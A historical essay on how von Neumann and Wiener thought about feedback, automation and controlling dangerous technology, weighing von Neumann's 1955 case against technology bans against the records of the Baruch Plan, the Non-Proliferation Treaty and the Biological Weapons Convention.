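# Von Neumann, Wiener and the control of advanced automation, 1945–1964

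## Von Neumann, Wiener and the meanings of control

In the two decades after the Second World War, several of the scientists who had built the first electronic computers and automatic control systems asked whether it was safe to let such machines develop freely and, if not, who should restrain them. Two mathematicians took the best-known positions. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in a 1955 essay that nobody can ban dangerous technologies and that safety depends on continual good judgment. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused military work after 1945 and wanted scientists, unions and the public to limit the uses of automation, meaning machines that regulate their own operation. Both men talked about control, but the word had several different meanings.

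Wiener was a famous child prodigy who earned a college degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He taught at MIT from 1919 until his death. Von Neumann worked in pure mathematics, physics and economics, where he and Oskar Morgenstern wrote the founding book of game theory. He was a strong supporter of the military and liked to attend nuclear-weapons tests, according to Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way*.

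### Guns, bombs and computers

On 20 September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and asked for work where he might be useful (quoted in Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). He soon took up the problem of shooting down aircraft. Shells took time to climb, and aircraft had become so fast that gunners had to aim at where the plane was going to be.

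Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained why one could hope to predict where a plane would be when a shell reached it. A straight-line forecast works well until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to swerve. His swerves are limited because too sharp a turn would make him black out or tear the plane apart, the control surfaces take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on the manoeuvres of his training. So his past path carries some information about his future one. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the prediction as a statistical problem. If x(t) is the plane's position at time t and the shell needs *a* seconds to arrive, the apparatus has to compute an estimate *p* of x(t + a) from the positions observed up to time t. They defined the best rule as the one that minimises the average of (x(t + a) − p)².

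The apparatus was never used in combat. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing on Wiener in The New York Review of Books, said that the Army could not wait for it and took a simpler design from Bell Laboratories. Wiener himself said that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for curved paths. The project still shaped his thinking. The system usually included a human gun-pointer, so the designers had to describe his reactions mathematically, as they would for any other component. Wiener also noticed that this was his second attempt at a machine to take over a human function. In 1940 he had sent Bush a plan for a digital electronic computer, which required that nobody intervene between entering the data and getting the final result.

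Von Neumann's wartime interest in computers had much to do with explosions. In 1944 the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, worked mainly on the plutonium bomb and on implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to crush the plutonium inward. Mathematicians can seldom solve the equations for shock waves by formula, so they have to calculate the answers numerically. Montagnini (2017), in *The Preliminary Phase of the Princeton Meeting*, connects this need for calculation with the changes that von Neumann requested in ENIAC, the electronic computer then being built at the University of Pennsylvania, and in the plans for its successor. Early in 1945 he asked two Los Alamos physicists, Stanley Frankel and Nicholas Metropolis, to prepare a very large calculation for ENIAC. Metropolis remembered it decades later as work towards the hydrogen bomb. Montagnini hypothesizes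 that its purpose was to check whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

By October 1945 von Neumann wanted a computer for experiments with computing itself, not tied to any particular military or industrial problem, and he went on to build one at the Institute for Advanced Study. Users could change its program, whereas older calculating machines had their operations fixed in advance. Wiener's predictor was meant to steer a gun, while von Neumann's computers produced numbers for physicists, who then decided what to do with them.

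### Feedback and homeostasis

Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996) begins its history of control engineering with the governor of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve; if it runs too slowly, they drop and open the valve. This is an example of feedback, in which information about a system's results returns to the system and corrects what it does next. Engineers call it negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

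Feedback can also wreck the machine. Suppose the engine is running 10 revolutions a minute too fast, and each correction changes the speed by *k* times the error, so that an error *e* becomes (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, the error falls to 5, then to 2.5, and keeps shrinking. With k = 2.5, it becomes −15, then +22.5, and grows with every correction. Engineers call this failure hunting. Wiener described it in the steering engine of a ship, where overly abrupt feedback makes the rudder overshoot its mark, then overshoot further on the other side, until the mechanism breaks down. He and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether patients ever did anything similar when reaching for a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately said that they did, and identified the condition as purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum.

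The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who joined the group early, wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the common element was the information travelling round the circuit, and that energy was irrelevant. One theory could therefore cover an engine, a gun and a nerve. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" for this study of control and communication in animals and machines. The word comes from the Greek for steersman, as does "governor".

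Homeostasis is the stability that feedback can produce in a living body or, by extension, in a society. Human body temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C because sweating and shivering correct departures from it. Walter Cannon, a Harvard physiologist who had worked with Rosenblueth, coined the term. Wiener agreed that societies contain feedback loops, but he declined when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to give much of his energy to social problems. He replied that good statistics need long runs under nearly constant conditions, which society does not supply. Steel figures from before and after the Bessemer process, for instance, cover two different industries. He doubted that cybernetics could do much to solve social problems.

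### From the Princeton meeting to the Macy conferences

The letters of 1944 and 1945 are strong evidence against the familiar claim that von Neumann and Wiener were opposites from the start. Dyson complained that Steve Heims's joint biography of 1980 made von Neumann the evil genius of science at war and Wiener the good genius of science at peace. In a popular version of the story, Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Paradigms Past* (1998), von Neumann wrecks Wiener's hopes for a research centre to get money for his own computer.

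On 17 October 1944 Wiener wrote to von Neumann about a possible post-war conference on computing machines, communication and control engineering. In December he sent out invitations to a smaller meeting in his own name and those of von Neumann and the Harvard computer designer Howard Aiken. The group met in Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945. Von Neumann spoke on computing machines and Wiener on communication engineering. The next day McCulloch and the neuroanatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó described the organisation of the brain. Von Neumann insisted on confidentiality. Wiener, later a public critic of secrecy in science, explained this to Rosenblueth without complaint, saying that government departments controlled parts of the work and it was best not to stir up a fuss.

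Von Neumann then divided the participants into four working groups, on prediction, statistics, differential equations and neurology. Wiener noticed that nobody had been assigned to study the passage from the computing machine to the control machine, which he thought was among the most important parts of the project. He claimed it for the prediction group, which he shared with the young logician Walter Pitts. In *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a study of how Wiener's conception of cybernetics changed, Sugimoto (杉本) finds that Wiener stressed negative feedback in 1943, turned to control mechanisms in 1944 through his exchanges with von Neumann, and had made communication the common subject by the 1945 meeting.

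Through the spring and summer Wiener worked to bring von Neumann to MIT as head of mathematics. A permanent society for the new field was to follow. In July he told friends that von Neumann was "in the bag". The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. A few days later von Neumann received MIT's offer, at a salary of $15,000, but he stayed in Princeton. Montagnini dates a clash between the two men, "or at least a strong cooling", to that autumn, when Wiener was in a crisis of conscience over the use of the bomb.

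Von Neumann and Wiener nevertheless continued to work in the same field. When von Neumann began work on his computer in 1946, Wiener recommended Bigelow, who became its chief engineer. That November, von Neumann sent Wiener a long letter about how to investigate the brain, and wrote that he felt "an intense need" to discuss the subject with him. Dyson bases his case against Heims partly on this letter, which is good evidence because von Neumann wrote it more than a year after Hiroshima.

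They also met at the Macy conferences, ten small gatherings held between March 1946 and April 1953 with support from the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. McCulloch chaired the meetings, which brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, von Neumann and Lorente de Nó opened the first conference with surveys of digital computers and of neurophysiology, and Wiener followed with automatic self-regulation. Both mathematicians claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, though no economist or political scientist attended the main series. At the sixth conference, in March 1949, the members adopted Wiener's word "cybernetics" for the conferences' title, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears. Von Neumann was absent but sent a message saying that,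 by his count, the brain had too few neurons to account for human abilities, and Pitts found a mistake in the calculation.

According to the Society's account, neither man attended from March 1951 onwards. The Society compiled that account largely from later histories because the first five conferences left no published proceedings. Wiener's bitter break with McCulloch came in the winter of 1951–52, so if the attendance record is right, the break cannot explain why Wiener stopped attending. Von Neumann's absence is a little easier to explain, because McCulloch told the 1952 conference that secrecy now prevented some members, including von Neumann, from presenting relevant work. Wiener and von Neumann had worked on the same science for years, and Dyson attributes their later distance to von Neumann's willingness to take government money for his research, which Wiener would not do.

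### Five things that "control" can mean

Mindell separates technologies of control from the control of technology, and notes that engineers use many political words, such as governor, stability and servo (from the word for slave). This shared vocabulary makes the different meanings of control easy to confuse. In a company's automatic chemical plant, for example, a computer reads temperatures and pressures and works the valves. It controls the process by feedback, as a governor controls an engine. Who controls the computer, and what else the company or the state may do with the plant, are separate questions.

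Operator control is the power of the people running a machine to understand, redirect or stop it in time. At the plant, the shift engineer has it if she can see why the computer is closing a valve, change its instructions and shut the reactor down before it overheats. A stop button doesn't give her this control if the reactor explodes in two seconds and she needs ten to understand what is wrong.

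Public control is restraint from outside, by law, public bodies, unions or professionals who refuse to take part, and it does not require knowing how to operate a plant. A licensing board can forbid the plant to open near a town, a union can bargain over how many jobs the company abolishes, and engineers can refuse to design it.

In the control of people, the system regulates the people themselves, much as Wiener's equations had to include the gun-pointer. The same computer that regulates the valves could set the pace of the remaining workers, assign their shifts and select which of them to dismiss.

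Surveillance is systematic watching to detect or prevent forbidden acts. A company might film every worker and store every message in case somebody plans sabotage or passes a formula to a rival. Inspection is narrower, because it checks sites and materials against an agreement. If governments have agreed not to make a certain poison, inspectors may visit a plant, count the drums of raw material and compare the total with the owner's declaration. They can do this without a file on each employee. The boundary is not perfectly firm, since an inspector who distrusts the declaration may ask to read the staff's messages too.

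A person can consistently want one of these kinds of control and refuse another. A plant's owner may spend heavily on operator control, because explosions are expensive, while fighting every licensing board. A trade unionist may demand a public say over automation but reject cameras on the factory floor. A government may welcome foreign inspectors at its chemical works but refuse to watch its citizens. Von Neumann could therefore doubt that bans on technology would work without giving up on operators who can stop a machine. Wiener could spend years on the theory of automatic control and still oppose its use to manage people.

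### Written words and remembered words

Much of what people repeat about these two men, especially von Neumann, comes from friends and colleagues who wrote it down years later. A person's own text, or a transcript made at the time, is stronger evidence than such recollections. For instance, nobody has found a record of von Neumann's talk at Princeton in January 1945, so Montagnini reconstructs it from what Metropolis and a colleague remembered in 1982 of his conversation at Los Alamos around the time of the talk. Their recollections give a fair idea of his interests but don't justify attributing specific statements to him.

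Recollections are still useful, particularly where a dated document can correct them. When asked long afterwards why the planned society had failed, Bigelow partly blamed a clash of personalities among the organisers. The surviving letters contain no sign of a clash before August 1945, which suggests that the quarrel he remembered was real but came too late to explain the first months of the project.

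A person's own writing is not reliable on every point either. In *Cybernetics*, published only three years after the Princeton meeting, Wiener placed it in the winter of 1943–44, a year too early, and Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, still dated it to 1944. *Cybernetics* is excellent evidence of what Wiener thought in 1948, but his letters from the time are better evidence for the date of a meeting.

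## Von Neumann's 1955 argument against banning dangerous technologies

Von Neumann published his best-known statement on dangerous technology himself, so the record of it does not depend on anyone's memory. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) asked how a politically divided world could live with inventions that affected all of it. Fortune printed the essay in June 1955, in a series in which prominent Americans imagined the country in 1980. In *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, Ellenberg (2025) names the politician Adlai Stevenson, Chief Justice Earl Warren and the union leader George Meany among the other contributors, and describes von Neumann's article as the exception in a cheerful collection. The byline identified von Neumann as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons production and reactor development.

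Fortune's web copy of the essay ends partway through a passage on nuclear reactors. Fabius Maximus' blog post *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* includes the rest, with the blogger's annotations, but abridges the passage on military instability.

### An earth too small for its technology

Von Neumann argued that the crisis arose because the world was running out of room for industrial growth by the middle of the twentieth century, not because of accidents or anyone's mistakes. In his view, the world had coped with that growth since the eighteenth century because industry and trade could spread over more territory and governments could bring more of the world into larger political units.

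His explanation depends on what people do with extra speed. The industrial revolution brought more energy, better control and faster communication, and each made the other two more effective. People mostly used the speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits still set the pace. Suppose an army's staff can wait ten hours for an answer from a unit in the field. If its riders cover 10 kilometres an hour, it can command units up to 50 kilometres away. With a telegraph it can command a continent, although the officers think no faster. This growth has to stop when the territory is the whole earth.

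The problem first appeared in war. By 1940, von Neumann wrote, even the larger countries of western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. People had observed during the First World War that a British admiral could lose the empire in one afternoon, yet the navies of that time were fairly safe from technological surprise. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure. He thought that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Such conditions would have led to war in any earlier century, he argued, but he thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether they would do so by 1980.

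### Automation as a useful technology

Von Neumann expected automation to advance quickly, along with nuclear energy, communications and control of the climate. He traced its development from the governor of the steam engine through the telephone relay and the vacuum tube to the new semiconductor devices. Engineers had also learned to manage very large numbers of these parts in one machine. Some machines had 10,000 vacuum tubes and performed millions of operations a second, with perhaps a few errors a day or a week. Von Neumann had no doubt that people would use such machines to run industrial processes and plan logistics and whole economies.

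In this passage, von Neumann described the machines' actions as "regulated, preplanned", and he expected them to add to the efficiency that simpler automatic controls had already brought to industry. He wrote that improvements in control were really improvements in communicating information, which is close to Wiener's view. He did not suggest here that a machine might resist its operators or escape from them. He also did not ask who would lose work, or what would happen if a machine changed its own rules.

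Von Neumann thought the danger lay in what people might do with powerful tools. He wrote that technology provides means of control that are "applicable to any purpose, indifferent to all". One of his examples was the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He also thought people could melt ice sheets by spreading thin layers of dark material on them, for about the cost of building a railway system. A government might do this to improve its own weather and ruin another country's. The knowledge needed for the most constructive schemes could also be used for climatic warfare, and the effects would reach every country, whether or not it had agreed to them.

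Von Neumann refused to treat the bomb as a uniquely wicked invention. He thought that nuclear energy, automation and climate control were all useful, that all of them could be used for destruction, and that the most useful techniques might also be the most destabilising. The last claim fits nuclear energy and climate control much better than vaccination, which is extremely useful but hardly destabilises anything. Nuclear energy and climate control are both valuable and dangerous because their effects are so large.

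### The premises of the case against prohibition

Von Neumann began by ruling out a ban on "this or that apparently particularly obnoxious form of technology". He called it a pseudosolution and gave several reasons.

One reason von Neumann gave against banning dangerous technologies was that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones. In the long run, he argued, the sciences and technologies depend on each other so much that people could suppress one branch only by ending all technological progress. In the short run, the harmful and useful techniques, which he called the lions and the lambs, are too close together for anyone to sort. As evidence, he noted that officials had worked hard to keep classified military science apart from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps five years. He guessed that a separation of useful subjects from harmful ones would break down within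 ten.

Von Neumann's figure for secrecy was a rule of thumb, and he cited no cases to support it. It does fit the most famous case, the atomic bomb. The United States exploded its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, with help from spies. Von Neumann added that a ban has to last, whereas a military secret can serve its purpose by providing a lead of only a few years.

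The history of secrets is evidence about knowledge, but a ban can apply to other things. A government may know exactly how a bomb works and still have no plutonium. If the forbidden activity needs a rare material or a very large plant, officials can try to control either one after the knowledge has spread. Von Neumann's examples do not show that such control is impossible.

He also expected governments to cheat. When a forbidden technique has a military use and is only a short step from permitted ones, a government that takes the step gains an advantage over those that obey. A simple calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how good enforcement would have to be. Suppose that a successful secret violation is worth G to a government, that inspectors catch violators with probability p, and that a government loses L if caught. A government gains on average by cheating when (1 − p)G is greater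 than pL, so p must be at least G/(G + L) to remove the incentive. Inspectors have to catch one violator in ten if the penalty is nine times the gain, half if the two are equal, and nine in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty. Nuclear weapons make cheating harder to deter, because other governments may be afraid to punish a country that has already finished its bomb.

Von Neumann concluded that a ban needs worldwide enforcement because any country might cheat. He argued that an authority able to enforce it would have to be so powerful and perfect that its existence would show that nations had already resolved their conflicts. Rival governments will not create such an authority, although their rivalry is the reason people want one.

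This is a good objection to a world government meant to ban whole branches of science, but it is weaker against limited agreements, which may need much less enforcement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not create a world authority, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. So the power an authority needs depends on how easily the parties can detect violations, which von Neumann did not discuss.

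He thought the most important reason was cultural. Prohibiting invention, he argued, goes against the spirit of the industrial age, and people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened and destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. Even the recent wars had not destroyed that faith. The worst-hit regions had rebuilt their industries with remarkable energy.

This argument is independent of the others, because voters and governments might refuse a ban even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. It is also the hardest to test. Societies sometimes stop research. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, and most complied. But they resumed within about a year under safety rules, and von Neumann would probably have considered that outcome typical.

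### Inspection from the Baruch Plan to Open Skies

Nearly ten years of diplomacy had given grounds for von Neumann's doubts about enforcement. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, a diplomatic body separate from the American agency, to propose a way of eliminating atomic weapons. The State Department asked five consultants to help prepare the American position. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company.

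Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started, like von Neumann, from the fact that the work leading to atomic power and to bombs is identical for much of the way. They concluded unanimously that a ban on weapons would give no security if it relied on inspection alone. Inspectors can't look intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of the principle on which it works. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and check where scientists, and probably students, were working, which would come close to surveillance of a whole profession. Able people would not want such a dreary job, and constantly questioning a country's good faith would feed the suspicion that tempts governments to cheat.

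Barnard and colleagues still thought control was possible, and their plan contains a reply to the argument about lions and lambs. They sorted operations by how quickly somebody could use them to make bombs, rather than trying to separate good science from bad. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so an international authority would own or lease the deposits. It would also run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all the research on explosives. Nations could keep radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and even some power reactors. The authority would "denature" the fuel for these reactors by mixing it with material that made it useless for bombs until somebody separated it again. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make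 a few weapons.

The plan also made the inspectors' work easier. If every country has its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors must find out whether a lawful plant is doing something unlawful. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is illegal and its discovery is a warning. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move as the science changed, and wanted the authority to keep redrawing it. They also acknowledged that the problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy had come from clay or iron instead of uranium.

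On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international authority and added swift punishment for violators, whom no great power could protect with its Security Council veto. Baruch warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and he thought the public overestimated the protection that denaturing gave. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the whole system was working.

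The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. He proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946) reported in a diplomatic telegram. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could look inside the Soviet Union. The negotiations failed. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Most of these papers concern the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

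The failure fits von Neumann's claim that an authority can be effective only if the trust it is supposed to create already exists. Barnard and colleagues had hoped instead that governments would learn to cooperate by running the atomic industry together. The authority was never set up, so nobody found out who was right.

The Open Skies proposal came a few weeks after von Neumann's essay, so he cannot have been answering it, but it shows how far official hopes had shrunk. On 21 July 1955, in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons. He proposed a more limited step instead, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the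 air. The photographs might reveal preparations for a surprise attack, though not every hidden bomb.

According to *Open Skies*, a study of the plan and its later revival, Eisenhower's government also wanted to use the proposal to test how serious the Soviet Union was about disarmament and to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet military. Soviet leaders saw the plan as spying and rejected it. About two dozen countries signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. This order of events fits von Neumann's argument fairly well.

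### The test of nuclear non-proliferation

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a partial ban. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects the nuclear material of members without nuclear weapons.

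Von Neumann was right that useful and harmful techniques lie close together, as uranium enrichment shows. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. To make reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. To reach nearly 90 per cent, which is enough for a bomb, it has to remove only about 167 more, which leaves 7 in 8. The count is idealised, since real plants lose some uranium-235, but most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb has already been done in ordinary reactor fuel. Plutonium raises a similar problem. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

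Knowledge also spread, roughly as von Neumann expected. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Nuclear weapons spread much less. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than half a century later, there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Fabius Maximus makes a similar observation in a note beside von Neumann's prediction that the world would become more dangerous as other nations armed. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

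It is uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. Some countries did not build nuclear weapons because they had an American or Soviet ally to protect them, or because bombs are expensive. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s, and could threaten to withdraw its support. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Governments had an incentive to cheat, but for most the gain was small enough, or the likely penalty large enough, that they did not try.

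No world authority of the kind von Neumann described was behind this. Inspectors can report a violation, but only governments can punish it, and the permanent members of the Security Council still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Enforcement was patchy and unequal, and it depended heavily on two superpowers that opposed each other on almost everything else. It still seems to have slowed the spread of weapons a great deal, which counts against von Neumann's claim that only a near-perfect authority could work.

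The test is not entirely fair to von Neumann, because he wrote about prohibiting invention and development, and the treaty forbids neither nuclear physics nor reactors. The states that already had bombs kept and improved them. Non-proliferation shows that governments can restrict who possesses a technology when it depends on a scarce material and very large plants. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought such restrictions could go further. He accepted that the Baruch Plan had failed politically, but wanted policymakers to revive its search for ways to restrict bomb materials without depriving any state of the benefits of nuclear energy.

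### The test of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention comes closer to what von Neumann had in mind, because it forbids development as well as possession. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its negotiators faced an extreme form of the problem of the lions and the lambs. A laboratory needs dangerous microbes to make vaccines against them, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. The negotiators therefore banned biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. Under this rule, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, but the convention did not provide for inspectors, and an inspector could not tell the purpose by looking at a fermenter.

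The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the records of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, which hid much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

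This example strongly supports von Neumann's argument. The useful work provided cover for the harmful work, and a secret arsenal was more valuable because other countries obeyed the convention. Some former participants have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Barnard and colleagues had feared this effect in 1946, when they wrote that suspicion is itself a strong incentive to secret work. Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and wanted to protect commercial secrets.

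The convention has not been a complete failure, however. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for a world authority. The country gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its generals had limited use for germs that might drift back over their own troops. No government today openly defends having biological weapons, which suggests that an industrial society can come to reject a weapon without rejecting the science behind it, in this case microbiology, and without first suffering the disaster that von Neumann thought necessary.

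The two treaties suggest that some restrictions can work even when useful techniques are close to harmful ones. Nuclear inspectors can count bomb materials, but counting would be of little use to biological inspectors, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days. Von Neumann's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and quick to copy, and weakest for those that depend on physical inputs that are hard to obtain.

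The treaties also cast doubt on his insistence that a separation must last. A ban that delays a danger for thirty years fails by that standard, but governments may need that time to prepare. Von Neumann had reason to value delay, since he asked whether people could adjust quickly enough.

### Small correct decisions

Von Neumann thought it would be much better to abolish war than to prohibit technology. He took the wish to abolish war seriously but doubted that it would last. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived twenty years of political strain, and the memory of the Second would fade too. War had certainly become more dangerous, but people had believed this before and had still fought wars. He saw no guarantee that a real danger would restrain them better than a convincing appearance of danger had.

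In von Neumann's view, the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year. He expected that these would have to include new political forms and procedures, but he did not describe any. Even modest technological changes had transformed politics in ways that nobody could predict, and most first guesses about them had been wrong, so he advised readers not to take either present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously. He thought it unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance, and named only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

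The essay offers very little as a policy. A policy has to settle who decides, what they may do, and what happens when they are wrong, and the essay covers none of this. A minister could not tell from it whether to license a reactor, sign a treaty or fund a weapon. It is closer to advice on how to make policy. A government that followed it would distrust grand permanent schemes, take limited steps and revise them as it learned more.

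His own forecasts support the advice. He expected that within a few decades energy might be as free as air and people would be intervening in the climate on a huge scale. A treaty written in 1955 around those expectations would have dealt with the wrong problems. Later arms control also resembled the small decisions he recommended more than the Baruch Plan, although several of the steps were bans. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and banned some nuclear tests. The non-proliferation treaty followed, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency gave its inspectors wider rights after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

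Von Neumann's requirement that decisions be "correct" is hard to meet because small risks accumulate. Suppose that the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding one from 1955 to 1980 is about 78 per cent, and over a century it falls to about 37 per cent. If good decisions also halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of never making a fatal mistake is about 82 per cent. Decisions therefore need to make later years safer as well as avoid disaster in the current one. For that, the new political forms that von Neumann left undescribed matter much more than patience.

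Von Neumann's diagnosis is hard to reconcile with his remedy. Step-by-step correction works when people have time to notice an error and repair it, but he had just argued that a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone could respond. He took comfort from humanity having survived similar tests, though he had also explained that those tests were different because people then had more of the earth to expand into. Past survival is weak evidence anyway, because nobody would be alive to consider the question if humanity had not survived.

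In the essay, von Neumann rejected bans on invention and development, but he did not object to licences, safety rules, inspections or agreements about how governments use the technologies they have. The commission on which he sat had been able to license private reactors since 1954, and he gave no sign that he thought this futile. He also did not propose that governments watch everyone who might invent something dangerous, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom much later argued some technologies might require. He left the decisions to people who would judge each case as it came. In 1955 he was one of those people, and others recalled that he was much less patient in private than in print.

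## What von Neumann's official record and remembered remarks show

Most of the evidence that von Neumann was impatient or frightened comes from remarks that his second wife Klára, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and a writer for Life magazine wrote down after his death. Outside the 1955 essay, his own words in a book review, lectures, letters and sworn testimony are calmer and mostly technical.

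### The review of *Cybernetics*

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener warned about what automatic factories might do to workers. Von Neumann had an obvious opportunity to agree or disagree when he reviewed the book for *Physics Today*. In the review, *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine* (1949), he called the book "a first, daring attack" on what might become a great subject. He expected some specialists to think that Wiener had overemphasised feedback, but he excused the exaggeration because the approach was fresh. He disliked some of the mathematics in the third chapter.

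Von Neumann gave three paragraphs to entropy and information, including a short history that mentioned his own work on quantum mechanics. He gave one sentence to the social implications, calling Wiener's references to them interesting. He did not respond to Wiener's criticism of game theory.

Von Neumann described feedback in terms of a "desired" relationship between a mechanism and its surroundings, but he did not ask who decides what is desired. That question hardly matters for a thermostat, but it matters in a factory, where the owner may want to employ fewer workers.

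This silence is weak evidence of indifference, because von Neumann wrote that a review could not cover every relevant aspect of the book, and he was writing for physicists. But it does show that he passed up a good chance to discuss the control of automation.

### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines seems a more likely place to find a warning. In September 1948 he gave a lecture in California, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which he described as only a general outline. He treated the parts of a machine as "black boxes", defined by what they do rather than how they work inside. He wanted a machine that could produce other machines, whereas Alan Turing's theoretical machines of 1936 produced only marks on a tape.

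His design has three parts. A constructor builds whatever a written description specifies, from a large supply of components. A copier duplicates the description. A controller has the constructor build the new machine and the copier duplicate the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine. If the description specifies all three parts, the result is a second complete machine that can do the same. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so the description does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever.

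Small changes to von Neumann's scheme give machines that "can reproduce themselves and, in addition, construct others", as the historian George Dyson quotes him in *An Artificially Created Universe*. Von Neumann compared this with a gene, which copies itself and also causes the cell to make enzymes. An accidental change in a machine's description could pass to later machines, like a mutation.

Von Neumann wanted to know whether self-reproduction by machines was logically possible. A machine that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would have more than a million descendants in three weeks, but he did not raise this prospect or discuss who might own such machines or how anyone would stop them.

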